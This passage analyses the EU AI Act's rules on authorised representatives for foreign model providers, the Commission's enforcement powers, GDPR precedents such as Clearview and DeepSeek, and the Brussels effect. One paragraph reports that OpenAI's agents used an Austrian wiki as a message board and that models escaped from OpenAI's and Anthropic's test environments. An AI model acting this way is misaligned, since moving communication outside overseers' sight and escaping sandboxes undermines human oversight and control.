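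Friedl is right that representatives under Article 22 can be fined themselves. For small and medium-sized firms, though, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A representative firm with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000 for neglecting its duties and €20,000 for giving an authority false information. If the AI Office supervises the provider, it is unclear whether the AI Office or a national authority would fine the representative. The Future of Life Institute text gives the AI Office exclusive powers over such providers but doesn't mention their representatives.

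For general-purpose models, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to appoint a representative, again up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask the provider to appoint one or to withdraw the model. But it is hard to see who could fine a model provider's representative for neglecting its tasks. Article 101 applies only to providers, and Article 99(4)(b) covers only representatives under Article 22. Member states might try to fill the gap with their own penalties, but only the Commission can enforce the chapter containing Article 54.

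### The older model: representatives under the GDPR

Many foreign companies already have a representative under Article 27 of the GDPR. That article requires one from companies that come under the GDPR only because they target people in the Union. It exempts public authorities, as well as companies that process data only occasionally, are unlikely to put people at risk by doing so, and do not process sensitive data or criminal records on a large scale. The AI Act has no comparable exemption for occasional business or for public bodies.

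A GDPR representative must be in a member state where some of the people whose data the company processes are located, while a representative under the AI Act can be anywhere in the Union. The GDPR representative answers questions from individuals as well as authorities and keeps a record of the company's data processing. Its role is otherwise narrower, because it does not have to verify that the company complies with the law, or resign and report the company if it does not.

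For several years it was unclear whether the representative was liable for the company's breaches. Recital 80 of the GDPR refers to enforcement proceedings against representatives if the company does not comply, and the European Data Protection Board accepted in its first draft of Guidelines 3/2018 that authorities could fine them. The Board dropped this from the final version and now considers a representative directly liable only for its own duties, such as keeping the record and giving information to authorities.

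The High Court in London came to a similar conclusion in *Rondón v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK* (2021). A man had sued the representative of a US company over his profile in a database that businesses use for money-laundering checks. The court threw out the claim, reasoning that if legislators had wanted representatives to be liable in the company's place, they would have said so in the articles. It still considered the representative more than a postbox. The judgment does not bind courts in the EU.

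The same reasoning fits the AI Act. Neither Article 22 nor Article 54 makes the representative liable for what the provider does. EU legislators have included such a rule elsewhere, in the medical devices law, which makes representatives jointly liable for defective devices in certain cases.

A company without a representative can be fined even when authorities have trouble reaching it. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €525,000 against Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and telephone numbers, for having no representative in the Union. It also ordered the site to appoint one or pay €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000. The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek was also slow to appoint a GDPR representative. It did so only in late May 2025, months after the Italian data protection authority had banned its service, according to *DeepSeek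 One Year Later* (2026).

### Who represents the labs?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from these requests that the office expects providers to have already appointed a representative, checked whether their models carry systemic risk, and prepared their documentation. He writes that supervision was very cooperative before August. Mätzler founded Prighter, a firm that represents model providers, so he has first-hand knowledge of the requests but also a commercial interest in providers taking the duty to appoint a representative seriously.

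The Act creates no public register of these representatives. The best public source is the summary of training data that every model provider must publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a field for the representative's name and contact details. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, has found 80 summaries, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and ByteDance. Its overview grades the summaries but does not list the representatives, so readers have to open a lab's summaries to find out who represents it.

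Some summaries leave the field for the representative empty. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names no representative for Apertus 1.5 and gives no reason, although Switzerland is outside the Union. The likely reason is the open-source exemption, because the model's weights are public. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). By that rule, training the largest version on text took about 7 × 10^24 operations. This is below the threshold for systemic risk, although training on images and audio adds to the total.

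### More than a letterbox?

The duties to verify and to terminate are meant to prevent a representative from merely storing a lab's documents and forwarding its mail, with no influence on what the lab does. A representative must end the mandate if it considers, *or has reason to consider*, that the provider is breaking the Act, and must immediately tell the authority why. The words "has reason to consider" mean that a representative cannot avoid this duty by failing to check. Losing its representative this way would be serious for a lab, because the AI Office would learn of the suspected breach from somebody who has seen the lab's files.

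The duty to terminate is so strict, however, that representatives may be reluctant to follow it. Even a minor breach triggers it, and the Act gives the provider no period to correct the breach first. AIAL found no training summary for 46 models that, on its preliminary assessment, need one, including models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a summary is in fact missing for a model released since August 2025, its provider is in breach of Article 53, and a representative that took Article 54 literally would have to terminate its mandate. The AI Office would then lose its contact in the Union while the provider was still in breach. A sensible representative would probably press the provider to publish the summary first, but Article 54 does not clearly allow this.

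The representative also has an incentive to stay and keep quiet about a provider's breaches. It loses a paying client if it resigns, and for models there is apparently no fine for staying silent. A subsidiary acting as representative is in an even more awkward position, because it would have to report its own parent. The answer to the letterbox objection is therefore stronger for high-risk systems, whose representatives can at least be fined, than for frontier models, whose representatives have the most to verify.

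## Can the EU make US and Chinese labs comply, and do its rules spread?

An authorised representative gives the AI Office a contact in the EU, but US and Chinese labs keep most of their engineers, servers and money elsewhere. If a lab does not cooperate, the Commission has to rely on its own powers over providers of general-purpose models.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers as steps of increasing severity. The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, and the lab must give it access, including to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can order the lab to meet its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in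 the EU. Before such an order, the two sides may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the lab can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Christoph, 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same maximum applies to a lab that gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model.

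None of these powers lets officials enter a lab's offices, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced detailed inspection rules for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a lab's own chatbot. Officials may enter business premises "located in the Union", copy records and question staff. They may also inspect remotely, and the AI Office can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses. But a visit to a sales office in Dublin may reveal little about a model trained in California. The Commission learns what happens inside a US lab mostly from the lab's own reports and from access to the model. Insiders can also contact it through a whistleblower tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

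A fine is much easier to collect inside the EU than outside it. Member states enforce the Commission's fines much like court judgments, so the Commission could collect from a lab's European bank accounts or from money its European customers owe. US courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. A lab with large European sales therefore has more reason to pay than one that earns nothing in Europe, which has little to lose except access to the market.

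Even losing access matters less to a lab that publishes its weights. A lab can block European users from a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. This problem is growing for the AI Office because open models are now close to the frontier. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives the example of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that developers ranked above the leading US models of July 2026 in a blind comparison of coding ability.

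### The first requests for information

In August 2026, the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gives that number for the questions about copyright, which went to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

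It is unclear whether a lab can ignore such a letter without risking a fine. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Euractiv describes a similar procedure for models, in which a lab risks a fine only after failing to answer a second request. But The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, who thinks a refusal alone can lead to a fine. The wording of Article 101 supports her, since it does not distinguish between first and second requests.

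The Commission has not named the recipients and regards the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*. No public source identifies a Chinese recipient, a Chinese reply or a later step against a Chinese lab. The recipients in "Asia" could be South Korean or Japanese. Still, it would be surprising if no Chinese lab had received a letter, because Virkkunen says the AI Office left out some providers with which it was already in close dialogue. The AI Office has been watching DeepSeek since at least January 2025, when an internal document raised concerns about government surveillance and military uses (Bertuzzi, 2025, *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*). DeepSeek and ByteDance have published training summaries, so they are not ignoring the Act altogether.

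More is known about the US labs. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. After escapes from the two companies' test environments, the Commission asked both how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the labs had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies while preparing formal investigations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

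The large US labs respond, but not always quickly. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. At that time, the Commission could not yet compel it to give access. Even with its new powers, the Commission is likely to remain short of staff. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

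### Clearview AI and DeepSeek

The Commission has not yet fined anyone under its new powers, so the best evidence on foreign companies that refuse to cooperate comes from the GDPR. Clearview AI, a US company, collected billions of photographs from the internet and sells police forces a tool that searches them by face. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

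There is no public record that Clearview has paid any of these penalties, which total roughly €96 million. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, and in 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Both steps target people who might travel to Europe, since the company has little there to seize. Clearview is an extreme case, however. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions across the EU, so they would lose more by leaving the market.

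DeepSeek had European users but apparently did not value them enough to comply at once. When the Italian data protection authority asked DeepSeek about its chatbot in January 2025, the company answered that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The authority found that Italians could still use the website, and it banned DeepSeek from processing their data two days after first writing to the company. The ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*.

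DeepSeek did make some concessions under pressure. It added a European section to its privacy policy in February 2025, and in May it appointed Prighter, Mätzler's firm, as its GDPR representative, a week after the Greek authority ordered it to do so. In June the Berlin authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and asked them to consider blocking it. The request puts pressure on two companies that do have a lot to lose in Europe, but it also leaves them to decide a difficult legal question.

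South Korea had much more success with DeepSeek. Within days, the company admitted that it had neglected Korean privacy law, withdrew its app, named a local representative and stopped sending users' prompts to another Chinese firm. The app was back in the app stores after ten weeks. *DeepSeek One Year Later* attributes this partly to the Korean regulator's reputation for tough enforcement, but acknowledges that a start-up with fewer than 200 employees may have been overwhelmed. Market size cannot explain it, because South Korea's market is far smaller than the EU's. DeepSeek also had to deal with one main privacy regulator in Korea and more than a dozen in Europe. The AI Act avoids having multiple regulators for models, because only the Commission supervises them.

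### Pressure from Washington

The US government may be a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the labs. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under its competition rules for digital platforms, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, fears that Washington will treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on US commercial interests too, he told Bertuzzi in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*.

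The AI Office still sent its requests a month after the threat. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has since promised to keep enforcing the rules despite US opposition to international regulation. But a request puts little burden on a lab. A large fine or an order to withdraw a popular US model would better test whether US pressure deters enforcement, and outsiders may never learn about cases that the Commission decided not to open. According to the omnibus, the high-risk rules were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the delay was not necessarily a concession to Washington.

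The US government can also cut Europe off from American AI models. In June 2026, US export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide, which made Chinese open models more attractive to European companies, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an analysis of Chinese labs' options in Europe. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. This gives Alibaba European business to protect, which makes it easier to regulate than a lab that only posts weights online.

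### The Brussels effect

A regulator may influence what companies do outside its territory even if it cannot reach every foreign company. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 and developed the theory in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because a single standard is cheaper or easier for them, from a de jure effect, in which other states adopt similar laws. She gives five conditions for the de facto effect.

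| Bradford's condition | What it means | How well AI models fit |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving the EU would cost a company more than complying | Well for the large US labs, poorly for DeepSeek |
| Regulatory capacity | The EU has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules | Strong powers, few staff |
| Stringent standards | The EU is willing to set stricter rules than others | Well for models; the high-risk rules are delayed |
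| Inelastic targets | Companies cannot escape the rules by moving elsewhere | Well, because the Act follows the market and not the company's seat |
| Non-divisibility | Separate versions for separate markets are impractical or too expensive | Well for training and testing, poorly for notices and individual features |

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in 2022 that parts of the EU's rules would spread both de facto and de jure. They thought the de facto effect was particularly likely for large US technology companies with high-risk AI systems. Nobody can test that part of the forecast until the high-risk rules apply. The evidence so far concerns general-purpose models and the transparency rules.

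Watermarks are the clearest example of how the Act's rules may spread beyond Europe. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* reports that Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text to comply with the Act. Readers will not notice the watermark, but software can detect it. Anthropic could probably switch it off for users outside Europe, since a lab can add this kind of mark while the model is writing. But the output rule gives Anthropic a reason to mark everything, because text written in Chicago may end up in Munich and Anthropic would otherwise need to know where the text will go. The announcement concerns the models in general and not just their European users, which suggests that the watermark will be worldwide but does not prove it.

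The code of practice for general-purpose models is weaker evidence that the EU's rules spread. It is voluntary and sets out how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a lab sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and applies that plan to each of its most capable models. A lab can hardly test a model for Europe alone, so what it does under the code benefits users everywhere. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act existed, and California has required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. The code may have made the labs' commitments more precise or harder to abandon, but it is hard to show that it changed what they do outside Europe.

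Meta refused to sign the model code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. It is still bound by the Act and, according to Christoph, can expect more requests for information than the signatories. Meta does not object to all EU codes, since it signed the separate one on marking AI-generated content. Of the roughly 190 organisations that have signed that second code, Huxiu names the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese company and finds no Chinese developer of large models. Huxiu argues that signing could help these developers in Europe but might also lead Beijing to restrict the export of their most advanced weights. No Chinese lab was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the model code either.

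Some companies have kept products out of Europe instead of changing them everywhere. The licence of Meta's Llama 4 withholds rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the EU. Apple released its AI features for the iPhone months later in the EU than in the US. These examples are evidence against a Brussels effect in AI, since they show that companies can treat Europe separately. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, because Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and Meta's dispute in 2024 was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training. Bertuzzi expects the AI Act to delay some advanced models in the EU by a few weeks, which would matter little to most users.

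DeepSeek is a better counterexample because it grew without relying on the European market. Its downloads rose 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model. It holds large market shares in China, Russia and Belarus, but its share in the West has stayed low. *DeepSeek One Year Later* concludes that a company can reach huge scale while treating Western markets as optional. This is consistent with Bradford's theory, which predicts compliance only from companies that need the EU market. But it means the effect is weakest for the labs over which the EU has the least direct power.

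*The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), by the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu, questions whether the right parts of the EU's approach would spread. It argues that product safety law, on which the Act is modelled, is poorly suited to the EU's wider aim of protecting fundamental rights. Other countries might copy the Act's risk categories and conformity assessments without the data protection and anti-discrimination laws that support them in Europe. What has spread so far partly supports this argument, since watermarks and safety reports are useful but don't help a job applicant rejected by a biased program.

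South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without an office in the country to appoint a domestic representative. The requirement resembles Articles 22 and 54 of the EU AI Act, but Korea may not have copied them. It has required some foreign internet companies to name a representative for data protection since 2019, the year after the GDPR took effect, so the GDPR is at least as likely a model. The Korean rule is also much milder, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (less than €20,000) for failing to appoint a representative.
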